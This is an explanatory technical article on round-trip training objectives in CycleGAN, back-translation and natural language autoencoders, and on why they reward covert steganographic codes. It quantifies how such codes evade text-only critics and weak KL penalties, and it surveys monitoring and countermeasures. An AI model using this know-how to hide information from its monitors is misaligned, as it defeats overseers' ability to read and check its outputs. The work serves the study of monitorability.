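# Round-trip training objectives in language models and the incentive to hide information

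## What a round-trip objective is and what it rewards

A round-trip objective is a training goal for a pair of machine-learning models. One model, the writer, turns a source (a sentence, a document, an image) into a message. A second model, the reader, sees only the message and tries to rebuild the source from it. Training rewards the pair according to how closely the rebuilt source matches the original. The method is appealing mainly because nobody has to supply a correct message, so a developer can train on any amount of unlabelled material.

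Translators run the same check by hand. One person translates a French letter into English, a colleague who has never seen the original translates the English back into French, and the client compares the two French versions. A close match suggests that the English was good, as long as the two translators are strangers. If they work together for years and the client pays them according to how closely the versions match, they can agree on a code. English "evening" covers both *soir* and *soirée*, so they can use a comma after it to mean *soirée* and no comma to mean *soir*. The code makes the French versions match more closely without improving the English.

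Four families of training methods have this structure. In back-translation, the writer translates a text and the reader translates it back. In paraphrase reconstruction, the writer rewords a sentence and the reader recovers the original wording. In summarize-then-expand training, the writer shortens a document and the reader regenerates all or part of it from the summary. Autoencoding, the oldest and most general of the four, trains a network to compress its input into a compact code and rebuild the input from that code. In a text autoencoder, the code is text. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 apply this method to a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The writer describes an activation in English, and the reader turns the description back into numbers.

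### The loss and the information it counts

All four families minimise some version of one loss:

L = E[ d(x, r(z)) ]

Here x is a source from the training data, z is the message the writer produces for it, r(z) is the reader's reconstruction, and d measures the mismatch between reconstruction and source. E is the average over sources and the writer's random choices. When the source is text, d is usually −log q(x|z), where q(x|z) is the probability the reader gives to the true source after seeing the message. For activations, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors.

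The message enters this formula only as the reader's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even require its meaning to be related to what the activation contains. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes the same loss as a game between a speaker and a listener, based on the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games. In such a game, a signal's only meaning comes from the convention the two players settle into.

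The log-probability version has an exact link to information theory. In 2003 Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, derived the bound

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|z)]

I(X;Z) is the mutual information between source and message, which is how much seeing the message reduces a perfect reader's uncertainty about the source, on average. H(X) is the entropy of the source, or the uncertainty before the reader sees the message. The last term is the round-trip reward, the average log-probability that the actual reader assigns to the true source. For text, this term is at most zero, and it reaches zero when reconstruction is perfect, which means the message contains all the information in the source.

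The proof starts from the definition I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), where H(X|Z) = −E[log p(x|z)] is the uncertainty about the source that remains after the message. Here p(x|z) is the correct distribution over sources given the message and how the writer behaves. It is usually impossible to compute, but any other distribution q gives the true source a lower log-probability on average, so replacing p with q can only lower the right-hand side. The difference is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the reader infers perfectly.

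H(X) depends only on the data, so neither model can change it. Maximising the reconstruction log-likelihood therefore maximises a lower bound on the information in the message. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, restates this result. Barber and Agakov's algorithm maximises the bound by alternately improving the writer with the reader fixed and the reader with the writer fixed.

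Squared error fits the same scheme less well. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for vectors of length one it equals a log-likelihood, up to scale and a constant, under a restrictive model of what the reader can believe. Because of this restriction, the objective misses some information. Suppose the source is one of four equally likely compass directions, and the message narrows it to "east or west". The message carries one bit but earns no reward, because the two remaining directions average to zero and the reader's best single guess is no better than before. Which information the objective misses depends on geometry, not on whether a person could have read it.

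Write M for the ordinary meaning of a message and Z, as before, for its exact wording. Since the wording fixes the meaning, the information splits cleanly:

I(X;Z) = I(X;M) + I(X;Z|M)

The term I(X;M) measures what the message openly conveys about the source, and I(X;Z|M) measures what the choice of wording adds, such as the information in the translators' comma. The round-trip reward rises with the sum, so a unit of information in the punctuation raises the reward as much as a unit in a plain statement.

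Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Because a message's ordinary meaning is hard to measure, *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compares two readers instead. One reader knows the code, and the other, called the sentinel, has similar abilities but does not know it. Each reader attempts some task with and without the message, and the improvement is the usable information that the message gives to that reader. The steganographic gap is the improvement of the reader who knows the code minus the sentinel's. Plain statements help both readers equally and cancel out, which leaves the information that the first reader recovers from the code and that the ordinary meaning does not state.

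### When hiding information pays

A reward that is the same whether information is open or hidden creates a reason to hide it only if four conditions all hold.

1. Credit for the reconstruction reaches the writer. If training updates only the reader, on messages that a fixed writer has already produced, a code earns the writer nothing.
2. The reader can decode the hidden part. A reader that trains alongside the writer can pick up whatever regularities the writer's wording acquires. A frozen reader responds only to regularities it already had.
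3. The source holds detail that the open message omits. When the plain text already determines the source, a code has nothing to add.
4. No other term of the loss charges for the hiding, or the charge is smaller than the gain.

In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, training rewards the writer for anything in its text that the reader can use, even though no gradient (the signal that shows how to adjust each weight) passes from reader to writer. The reader learns by regression, with the sampled descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The writer learns by reinforcement learning. It samples several descriptions of each activation, the current reader tries to reconstruct the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions with lower reconstruction error more probable.

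The message nearly always omits detail that would help reconstruct the original. A summary leaves out most of its document, and even a faithful translation loses the original's choice between near-synonyms, its word order and its punctuation, all of which an exact reconstruction needs. Tightening the bottleneck, the limit on a message's length or vocabulary, leaves less room for a hidden code but also forces the message to omit more detail, which increases the incentive to use one.

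Each of the usual countermeasures targets one of these conditions. Freezing the reader and injecting noise both limit what the reader can decode. Noise does this by lowering the channel's capacity, which is the most information that can reliably get through. Penalties for unusual text are meant to reduce the reward for hiding information, and how well they work depends on how large the penalty is compared with the reward gained by hiding.

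### A summary with thirty free word choices

Suppose the source is a company's quarterly report and the message is a 100-word summary. The summary leaves out three figures, each a number from 000 to 999, and nothing else in it helps anyone guess them. If all 1,000³, or one billion, combinations are equally likely, the missing figures contain 29.9 bits of information. That is 20.7 nats, the natural-logarithm units used for training losses (one bit is 0.693 nats).

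Now suppose that the summary contains 30 places where either of two words would do equally well, such as "start" or "begin", "big" or "large". These choices can form 2³⁰ patterns (about 1.07 billion, or 30 bits), just enough to give every combination of the three figures its own pattern. A reader that has learned which pattern stands for which combination recovers all three figures exactly. Its log-likelihood for them rises from −20.7 nats, the logarithm of one in a billion, to zero, and the summary still reads normally. If the task score is the share of reports for which a reader gets every figure right, the gap between the trained reader and the sentinel on Anwar and colleagues' measure is almost the full 100 percentage points.

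A common way to keep generated text natural is to add a critic, a model that learns to tell generated messages from ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary writers pick between these synonyms as if by tossing a coin. Across many reports, the coded summaries use one billion of the 1.07 billion possible patterns, all equally often. They differ from ordinary summaries only in that about 7 percent of the patterns never occur, a divergence of 0.07 nats per summary. A critic that sees only the summaries therefore has almost no evidence of the code. A critic that also saw the source reports could in principle do better, because the code gives each report a fixed wording. Anwar and colleagues make the general point that a code can be statistically perfect, in which case inspecting the text alone cannot reveal it and a detector has to look at what readers can do with the text.

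The KL penalty looks at something else. For each source it compares the writer's output probabilities with those of a reference model given the same source, typically a copy of the writer from before round-trip training. The reference gives each synonym pattern a probability of one in 2³⁰. The coding writer gives a single pattern a probability of one. The divergence is therefore the logarithm of 2³⁰, or 20.8 nats, for every summary. With a penalty of weight β, the code's net gain is

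20.7 − 20.8 β nats

which is positive whenever β is below about 1. At a weight of 0.1 the code earns 20.7 nats and costs 2.1. Smaller codes scale in proportion, since each synonym earns about 0.69 nats and costs 0.69 β, so no minimum size protects against them.

The break-even weight is 1 when the reward is measured in nats. If a training run scores reconstruction by squared error, the same argument holds, but the break-even weight depends on the scale of the error. If the reference model picks one word of each pair nine times in ten, a code that uses both words equally often incurs a penalty of 36 nats instead of 20.8, and it shifts the word frequencies enough for a critic to detect. A writer that keeps the nine-to-one ratio overall can still hide about 14 bits in the 30 choices, enough for one of the three figures.

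Because this reference model sees the source, the penalty favours openness in one respect. If the reference includes all three figures in one summary out of fifty, a writer that always includes them departs from it by the logarithm of 50, about 3.9 nats, and earns the same 20.7. Stating the figures plainly then incurs a much smaller penalty than using the code, as long as the summary has room for them. The code becomes attractive when a length limit means that each figure stated openly displaces other content.

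A reference model that never sees the source behaves differently. For any such model m(z), Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give a short derivation of the identity

average KL from writer to m = I(X;Z) + KL from p(z) to m(z)

where p(z) is the overall distribution of messages, pooled across all sources. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) uses the same split. The synonym example obeys it, since the reference there picks its synonyms without regard to the figures: 20.7 nats of information plus 0.07 nats of distortion in the pooled texts makes 20.8. The critic sees only the 0.07. The KL penalty charges for both.

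Divergences are never negative, so the average KL to a source-blind model is an upper bound on all the information in the message, open or hidden. If the average is 50 nats, no reader, however well trained, can extract more than 50 nats on average. However, the KL doesn't distinguish open information from hidden information, so a plain sentence about the company's revenue raises it just as a hidden code does.

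*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) combines the upper and lower bounds as H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R, where H is the entropy of the source, D is the reconstruction loss and R is the average KL to the blind model. If the models are flexible enough to make both bounds exact, minimising D + βR amounts to minimising H − (1 − β) I(X;Z). More information then always lowers the loss when β is below 1 and raises it when β is above 1, while at exactly 1 the loss is the same for every amount. In a toy problem whose hidden variable carried 0.5 nats about the data, the standard loss (β = 1) produced a code that carried 0.0002 nats, while the same model trained to hit a rate of 0.5 reached 0.4999. The paper aimed to stop autoencoders from ignoring their codes, but its analysis also implies that a blind penalty heavy enough to suppress a covert code in a summary by its weight alone would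 suppress the summary as well.

### An incentive is not yet a code

The arithmetic shows how much reward a code would bring once both models had learned it. Training still has to find such a code, and the difficulty depends on the kind of message.

When the message is continuous, like an image, the whole loop from source to message to reconstruction is differentiable. Training can pass the reader's error back through every pixel and compute which small change in each would have helped, so the writer doesn't have to search for those changes. This helps explain why the first clear demonstration of the problem came from CycleGAN, a 2017 image-translation system.

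Sampled text offers no such path. Reinforcement learning can only make more probable what the writer has already produced. If a writer chooses synonyms at random and the reader has learned to ignore the choice, neither can increase the reward by changing alone, because the reader would disregard any pattern the writer adopted and random choices give the reader no information. The pair can leave this position only through a correlation that already exists. For example, earlier training might lead the writer to use "large" slightly more often when the figures are large. The reader's regression can pick that up, the reward then favours samples that strengthen the pattern, and a code can grow one word at a time. The bound does not determine how often this happens, which has to be measured. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that reinforcement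 learning with a direct reward taught a model to pass hidden messages within about a hundred steps, and notes that if only the final outcome were rewarded, the model would have to discover for itself that a hidden trace is useful.

A round-trip reward falls between those two cases. It doesn't specify a code, but it immediately rewards any recoverable detail in each message. The distinction also affects how to interpret a lack of evidence for hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little such evidence in their explanations and credit the warm start, which was supervised training on readable summaries before reinforcement learning. They still think it likely that enough optimisation would produce a private code. A warm start makes a code harder to find by chance, but it doesn't reduce the reward for using one.

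### Four ways a message can fail

A covert code is one of several kinds of bad message that a round-trip objective can reward, and people often confuse it with three others. The quarterly report illustrates the differences.

A summary that hides figures in its choice of synonyms is an example of covert encoding. It reads well and everything it states is true, but the trained reader can recover three figures from it that no one else can.

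Open gibberish would be a string of fragments and stray symbols from which the trained reader rebuilds the report. An outsider's disadvantage may be just as large, but the text is obviously not a summary, so a person or an automatic filter can reject it on sight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use "steganography" for this case, meaning strings of tokens that no person can interpret but the reader can still invert. In some of their early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction score rose. Strange text is weak evidence of a code, however. Anwar and colleagues note that odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training and that a real code can look entirely normal.

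Verbatim copying needs no convention. The writer pastes in the report's first hundred words, or whichever hundred help the reader most. Any outsider can read them, so the steganographic gap is zero, but they are worthless as a summary or an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion and saw partial cases, in which explanations quoted whole sentences from the context. If the bottleneck is shorter than the source, the writer can't copy the whole source.

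A confabulation is a false or unsupported statement. For example, the summary might say that the company opened a factory in Leeds when the report mentions no factory. The reward can favour this sentence if it leads the reader towards "manufacturer, expanding, British" and all of that is correct. Lek and colleagues say that the training signal rewards text that helps to recover the activation, without requiring the source to support the claims that help. Denamganaï goes further and conjectures that reconstruction rewards text for distinguishing one source from another, but not for describing the source truthfully.

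Confabulation and covert encoding can overlap. If the summary places the invented factory in Leeds whenever margins rose and in Hull whenever they fell, the trained reader can recover the direction of the margins from a sentence that is simply false when read literally. Checking the summary against the report would expose the false claim but not the code. To find the code, someone would have to compare what the trained reader and an outsider can each recover from the same sentence.

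## Aerial photographs hidden in generated maps

CycleGAN converts images from one style to another, such as horses to zebras or aerial photographs to street maps. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, designed it to learn without matched pairs. A developer collects photographs and maps with no record of which map shows which place, and round-trip training makes up for the missing pairs. Zhu and colleagues cite human translators' habit of translating a text back as a precedent.

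### Two generators and two discriminators

The system trains four neural networks together. One generator, w, turns photographs into maps, and the other, r, turns maps into photographs. Each style also has its own critic, called a discriminator. The generators minimise

L = A(maps) + A(photographs) + λ ( E‖r(w(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖w(r(y)) − y‖₁ )

where x is a photograph, y is a map, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. Each A term is low when the generated images pass as real, and the discriminators train to raise it. The bracket is the cycle loss, to which Zhu and colleagues gave a weight λ of 10. In its first half, w is the writer, r is the reader and the map is the message. In the second half they swap roles.

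The map discriminator tests only whether a map looks realistic, so a realistic map of a different town would pass. The cycle loss is meant to tie each map to its own photograph, but neither term checks that the streets on the map match those in the photograph. The discriminator doesn't receive the photograph as input, and the cycle loss, like any round-trip loss, scores only the reconstruction.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that the rebuilt images were often close to the originals, even for aerial photographs and maps, where the photographs contain much more varied detail. They reported this as an observation about reconstruction quality, but it was also a warning sign that the generated maps might contain hidden information, because a street map doesn't normally record details such as the colour of a roof.

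### Dots on a white roof

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (full passes through the data), then gave it photographs it had not seen. One showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, but the photograph reconstructed from that map had the dots back in place. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

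They then amplified the contrast around each pixel of the generated map. This revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked blank, which stood out in comparison with a real map treated the same way.

A texture could be a harmless by-product, so the stronger evidence comes from damaging it. Chu and colleagues added random noise n to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed, averaged over 50 photographs:

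V = E‖r(w(x) + n) − r(w(x))‖₁

V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too small a change to see on the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had very little effect. The visible map consists mostly of such gradual variations, so most of the information used in the reconstruction came from the faint texture.

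An image has plenty of room for a code of this kind. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size Zhu and colleagues used, has 196,608 brightness values. Altering only the last bit of each eight-bit value can store 24 kilobytes, enough for a good JPEG of the whole photograph.

To test how the code was organised, Chu and colleagues also pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how the generated map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, the reader produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws. Each change spread far beyond the tree's location, but the tree still reappeared when they masked the distant pixels. The same change did not reliably produce a tree when added to an entirely different map, so its effect depended on the map.

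### Why the code appeared

Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to the difference in information between the two kinds of image. Many photographs fit the same map, differing in rooftop colour or the position of trees. A map with no hidden data therefore can't be used to reconstruct the original photograph exactly, but the cycle loss penalises any error in the reconstruction.

The researchers explain how the code arose in training using adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations chosen to force a network into a particular output. They picked a target photograph and an unrelated map, then adjusted the map's pixels by gradient descent to bring the reader's output closer to the target. Invisible changes to almost any map were enough to produce the target photograph. The cycle loss has nearly the same form as this attack, but training adjusts the writer's weights instead of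 the pixels of one map, so the writer in effect learns to generate adversarial examples against the reader.

Usually the network under attack is fixed, or its developers train it to resist. In CycleGAN, the reader and the writer minimise the same loss, so the reader's loss can fall when it becomes easier to steer. Chu and colleagues found that, as training went on, smaller changes to the reader's input were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) classify the CycleGAN result as collusion in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. They use the case to argue that exploiting a flawed objective is not limited to reinforcement learning.

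The information gap makes a code necessary for a perfect score, but later work found codes even without such a gap. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) trained CycleGANs to turn masks, simple drawings of where cell nuclei lie, into microscope images. Here the message is richer than the source, so the writer could have drawn every nucleus openly. Yet in one severe example, the generated image showed a single nucleus and the reader still recovered the mask almost perfectly. A hidden nucleus reduced the loss as much as a visible one, and Utz and colleagues suggest that missing nuclei hardly affect the discriminator's output, since an image with few nuclei still looks real.

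*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) reports hiding even in a one-to-one task, where the system swapped one computer-generated actor for another performing the same action. The evidence there is weaker because it consists mainly of the reader network's sensitivity to noise, and a network never trained on noisy images may be sensitive for other reasons.

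They also found a clear example of the harm. CycleGAN had to turn a frame from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* into a segmentation map, an image that colours each region by what it contains. It coloured a car as part building and part tree, but the reader still rebuilt the car perfectly, so the incorrect map received an excellent round-trip score.

### Adding noise to the map

If faint noise destroys the code, one remedy is to add noise during training, so that the network that writes the code can't use a faint signal. Bashkirova and colleagues did this for the game frames and for Google maps, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. They chose the smallest amount that made the reconstruction lose details that the translation should remove, such as road texture.

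They also tried a "guess" loss, which adds a discriminator that sees the original photograph and its reconstruction side by side, in random order, and has to guess which is the fake. They reasoned that an ordinary discriminator has a hard job because it never sees a real and a fake image of the same scene.

The honesty gap in the table measures hiding. It is the rise in reconstruction error when every pixel of the generated map is changed to the nearest colour in the map's proper palette, which wipes out faint texture. Noise sensitivity is how much the reconstruction changes when noise is added to the map, summed over a range of noise levels. Lower values are better for both. Accuracy measures how closely the generated maps match the true ones.

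| Data | Training | Honesty gap | Noise sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google maps | CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 | 0.233 |
| Google maps | with noise | 12.3 | 222 | 0.242 |
| Google maps | with guess loss | 7.5 | 235 | 0.241 |
| Game frames | CycleGAN | 27.4 | 447 | 0.226 |
| Game frames | with noise | 9.2 | 94 | 0.240 |
| Game frames | with guess loss | 11.4 | 213 | 0.237 |

Both remedies reduced hiding and slightly improved the maps. They also made the reconstructions less exact, as expected when a map hides less detail from the photograph. Neither removed the hidden code completely, and the system trained with the guess loss still tended to hide road markings. The guess-loss runs also used a much lower weight on the cycle loss (1 and 2 for the two directions on Google maps, against 10 and 10), so some of their improvement may come from the weaker incentive to hide information.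 The noise run on Google maps kept both weights at 10, so it is the cleaner comparison.

It isn't surprising that some of the code survived the noise, since a large image has room for a good deal of redundancy. Suppose the hidden signal has a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels and the noise has one of 8. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power), gives 0.044 bits per brightness value, or about 8,600 bits over the image's 196,608 values, if the code spreads each bit across many pixels. Noise still makes the code much smaller and harder to learn.

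Rounding the message is another way to damage it. In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) trained the writer on street scenes, using correct segmentation maps as well as the cycle loss. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Adding the cycle loss without rounding or noise lowered this score from 40.2 to 39.4 percent. Rounding each number in the message to one of four levels (2 bits) raised it to 45.1, while the best of nine strengths of Gaussian noise reached 42.1. Rounding to a single bit lowered it to 7.7.

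Rounding to 2 bits barely reduced the signal-to-noise ratio of the rebuilt image, from 25.37 decibels to 25.30, while the heaviest Gaussian noise reduced it to 18.74. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt assume from the better segmentation that rounding had effectively removed the hidden signal, but they did not measure this directly. Their message has 20 numbers per pixel, one for each class. At 2 bits each, these can hold up to 40 bits per pixel, more than the 24 the original photograph needs. The nearly unchanged reconstruction could mean that the network rebuilding the image had improved, or that much of the hidden signal was still there.

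### Filtering the map

Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed a denoiser between the two generators to strip faint, fine-grained signals out of the images. They turned daytime street scenes into night scenes to train another system, and their images worked better as training data than those from a standard CycleGAN or from two other image-translation methods, MUNIT and DRIT.

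Utz and colleagues later compared this approach with Gaussian noise and with their own filter, which removes the highest 50 percent of spatial frequencies, the finest detail in the image. They applied the denoiser and the filter only to the copy that goes to the reader. The discriminator and the user get the unfiltered image, so neither method has to blur the final product.

They judged each version by training a segmentation network on its generated images and testing that network on real microscope images. On the more varied of two datasets, the plain CycleGAN led to an F1 score of 68.6 percent, a measure that penalizes both missed nuclei and false detections. The denoiser raised this to 74.7 and the filter to 74.0. Under a stricter standard for what counts as a match, the filter led 67.4 to 62.4. Gaussian noise made training unstable, so it scored only 50.3 under the looser standard, with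 a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs. It also gave the nuclei a less realistic texture. On the simpler dataset, the filter scored 2 points higher than the plain CycleGAN and the denoiser nearly 2 points lower.

Utz and colleagues saw no hiding with their filter. With the denoiser, the reader still recovered some nuclei that were missing from the generated image, plausibly because the denoiser is differentiable, so the gradients that train the writer carry information about which patterns pass through. A filter with a sharp cutoff leaks less, but it removes real fine detail along with the hidden information. That loss matters little when the reader only has to outline nuclei, but it would matter more if the reader had to rebuild a photograph.

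### Giving the missing detail its own channel

Chu and colleagues proposed a different kind of remedy, which removes the need to hide information. The map would have a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, where the model generating it could store whatever the map leaves out.

*Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) implements a version of this, mainly to let one input have several valid outputs. The writer produces an image, another network produces a short code for the information the image lacks, and the reader receives both. Another discriminator keeps the codes close to a standard random distribution, so a user can draw a random code and get a new plausible output.

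Almahairi and colleagues tested Augmented CycleGAN on shoes and outline drawings of shoes. They compared it with Stochastic CycleGAN, which has random inputs but no code for the detail missing from an outline. Stochastic CycleGAN rebuilt shoes perfectly from generated outlines, including their colour, which an outline can't show. Given one of its own outlines with five different random inputs, it produced the same shoe every time. The random input did change the shoe when the outline was real and so carried no hidden signal. Augmented CycleGAN produced varied shoes in both cases, and noise on the outlines damaged its reconstructions less.

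Almahairi and colleagues conclude only that the information was no longer "completely hidden" in the outlines. The loss still allows the model to store information in the image as well as in the code. Image quality didn't suffer. When they searched for the random input that best reproduced a particular shoe, the average error was 0.070, against 0.079 for Stochastic CycleGAN. The method needs extra encoders and discriminators, though, and it makes the round trip less useful as a check on the image, because a good reconstruction may now depend heavily on a code that nobody can read.

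*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the hidden signal to handle content that exists in only one of the two styles, such as the place names on a map. A CycleGAN trained on maps with place names tends to print invented names on the maps it generates, because the discriminator tends to reject maps without lettering. In the opposite cycle, from map to photograph and back to map, it has to hide the real names in the photograph so that it can reproduce them on the reconstructed map.

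StegoGAN passes those names along separately from the photograph. While it converts a map into a photograph, a small network scores each internal feature between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to have no counterpart in photographs. The system separates out those features, generates the photograph from the rest, and adds faint noise to disrupt any hidden code. It then uses the separated features along with the photograph to reconstruct the map. During training, it also supplies them to the generator that turns photographs into maps, so that generator can pass the discriminator without inventing lettering. After training, the generator runs without these features and produces maps with no names.

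On French maps, 66.1 percent of StegoGAN's pixels were correct to within two brightness levels, compared with 15.1 percent for CycleGAN and 54.5 percent for the best of the other methods. On brain scans of healthy people, a detector found false tumour in 1.1 of every 10,000 StegoGAN pixels, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN. Realism scores improved on both datasets. However, StegoGAN's training process is more complicated and has two more settings to tune. One is a penalty that limits how many features are separated. Without it, the system passes everything through the open route, and the generated images become far less realistic. The separation is also rough. In the version Wu and colleagues adopted, it picked out rivers and major roads as well as lettering.

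### From pixels to words

The CycleGAN code relied on changes too faint to see, which is impossible in text because every word choice is visible. Text also has far less room for hidden information. The thirty synonyms in the quarterly-report summary carried 30 bits, while the last bits of the pixel values in a small image carry almost 200,000. A text code could pass on a few figures or a topic label, but not a second copy of a long document.

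Filtering is harder to apply to text. The hidden signal in the maps was in the fine detail and the visible content was mostly in the broad shapes, so Utz and colleagues could remove the signal and keep most of the content. Text is harder to separate this way because the choice between "big" and "large" may carry hidden information in one sentence and a real difference of tone in the next. The closest equivalent in text to adding noise is to have another model paraphrase the message, which can also change its meaning.

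The test Chu and colleagues used also applies to language models. Researchers can change the message in ways that preserve its ordinary meaning and see whether the reconstruction gets worse.

The largest difference is that gradients don't pass through sampled text, which makes it harder for a model to learn to hide a code there. This protection depends on the training method. Rounding also blocks gradients, but Löhdefink and Fingscheidt got around that by computing them as if rounding had changed nothing. A developer who uses a similar approximation for word choices gives the model that writes the text some of the gradient information that CycleGAN had.

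## Back-translation and language drift in machine translation

Neural translation systems learn mainly from parallel text, which pairs each sentence with a human translation. Parallel text is scarce for most languages, but single-language text is plentiful. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, used a round trip to turn single-language text into training data. Their method, back-translation, does not reward the model that produces the intermediate translation. Later methods added a reward, and some of the intermediate translations stopped being good ones.

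### Back-translation step by step

Suppose a developer wants a better English-to-German translator and has many German news articles with no English versions. Back-translation then takes four steps.

1. Train a German-to-English system on the parallel text.
2. Use it to translate the German articles into English.
3. Pair each synthetic English sentence with the German sentence it came from.
4. Mix these pairs into the parallel text and train the English-to-German system on everything.

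The German-to-English system (the writer) translates a German sentence x (the source) into synthetic English z (the message). For each synthetic pair, the English-to-German system (the reader) minimises −log q(x|z), which is the round-trip loss for text.

Sennrich and colleagues added 3.6 million synthetic sentence pairs to 4.2 million human-translated ones. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. The English-to-German score rose from 20.4 to 23.8 on one set of news articles and from 23.6 to 26.5 on another. When they instead left the English side of the added pairs empty, the score rose by only 1 point, so most of the benefit came from the synthetic English.

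The back-translated English didn't have to be very good to be useful for training. Sennrich and colleagues translated the same German text with three German-to-English models, which scored 22.3, 25.0 and 28.3 BLEU. The English-to-German models trained on their output scored 26.0, 26.5 and 26.6 on the newer test set. Improving the German-to-English model by six points therefore improved the English-to-German model by only 0.6. One likely reason is that the German side of every pair is real text, so the English-to-German model is always trained to produce proper German, even from clumsy English.

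### Where the gradient stops

Let w(z|x) be the probability that the writer produces message z for source x, and r(x|z) the probability that the reader assigns to the true source after seeing z. The average of log r(x|z) is the round-trip reward, and it has two gradients:

for the reader: E[ ∇ log r(x|z) ]

for the writer: E[ log r(x|z) ∇ log w(z|x) ]

Round-trip training can improve the reader's decoding of the messages it receives, and it can also make the writer more likely to produce messages that the reader decodes well. Back-translation trains only the reader, because the writer has finished training before the reader receives any synthetic sentences.

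The reader can still learn from the writer's habits of wording, but nothing makes the writer strengthen those habits or invent more useful ones. The first of the four conditions for hiding information is therefore not met.

### Repeated rounds and shared weights

That argument is weaker when the model trained on synthetic text in one round generates the synthetic text for the next. Sennrich and colleagues had already taken a step towards this when, to improve German-to-English translation, they generated synthetic German with the English-to-German system that back-translation had just improved.

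Unsupervised translation repeats back-translation in both directions without parallel text. Lample and colleagues set out an influential version in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2018). The current model translates real sentences from each language into the other, then learns to recover the originals from its translations. The improved model produces the next batch of translations. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented the method as a baseline with three equally weighted losses: this round-trip loss, a loss for repairing damaged sentences in a single language, and an adversarial loss that uses a discriminator to align the two languages. *Improving Zero-Shot Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2018) describes a similar loop of training, translating and retraining in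 one network that handles several translation directions.

When both directions share weights, every update to the reader also changes the writer, but training doesn't select those changes for making messages easier to decode.

Repetition can still lock in a bad convention, and copying is the clearest example. Suppose the German-to-English direction outputs its German input unchanged. The English-to-German direction then trains on pairs of identical sentences and learns to copy too. It copies real English instead of translating it, so the German-to-English direction also trains on identical pairs. Both round trips now reproduce their input perfectly, although the system translates nothing. Neither direction was rewarded for copying, but once both do it, the round-trip loss does not push either one to change.

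Smaller conventions can become fixed in the same way. Suppose German has two equally common, interchangeable words, *A* and *B*, and English has two interchangeable words, *a* and *b*. By chance, the first German-to-English model translates *A* as *a*, and *B* as *b*, 60 percent of the time. The English word then carries 0.03 bits of information about which German word the source used.

Whether the convention gets stronger depends on how the writer picks its words. If it samples them according to its probabilities, a reader that fits the data exactly learns the same 60 percent association in reverse. When that reader becomes the writer, it passes the same association back, so the convention doesn't grow. If the writer instead picks its most probable word every time, A always becomes a and B always becomes b. After one round, the reader has learned a perfect correspondence, and the English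 word carries a full bit.

This indirect pressure is weak compared with a reward. It can sharpen only distinctions that the models already make by accident, and it doesn't favour the ones that would help the reader most. The pressure is also limited because each direction is trained to produce sentences that people wrote, so its own odd outputs never become its training targets.

### What the noise was for

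The repair task in unsupervised translation uses noise mainly to prevent copying. A model that has to reproduce an intact sentence can copy it word by word without learning anything about the language. Attia and Fikri's version drops each word with a probability of 0.1 and shuffles words locally, with a window of three. The model has to supply the missing words and restore the original order, so it needs to learn what a well-formed sentence in that language looks like.

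Noise at this level would do less damage to a hidden code. If it drops each word of the quarterly-report summary with a probability of 0.1, all 30 free word choices survive only 4 percent of the time, so a code that needs every one of them would usually fail. A code with some redundancy could still carry up to 27 of the original 30 bits, because dropping a tenth of the symbols removes only about a tenth of the channel's capacity. Shuffling the words would lower this limit further.

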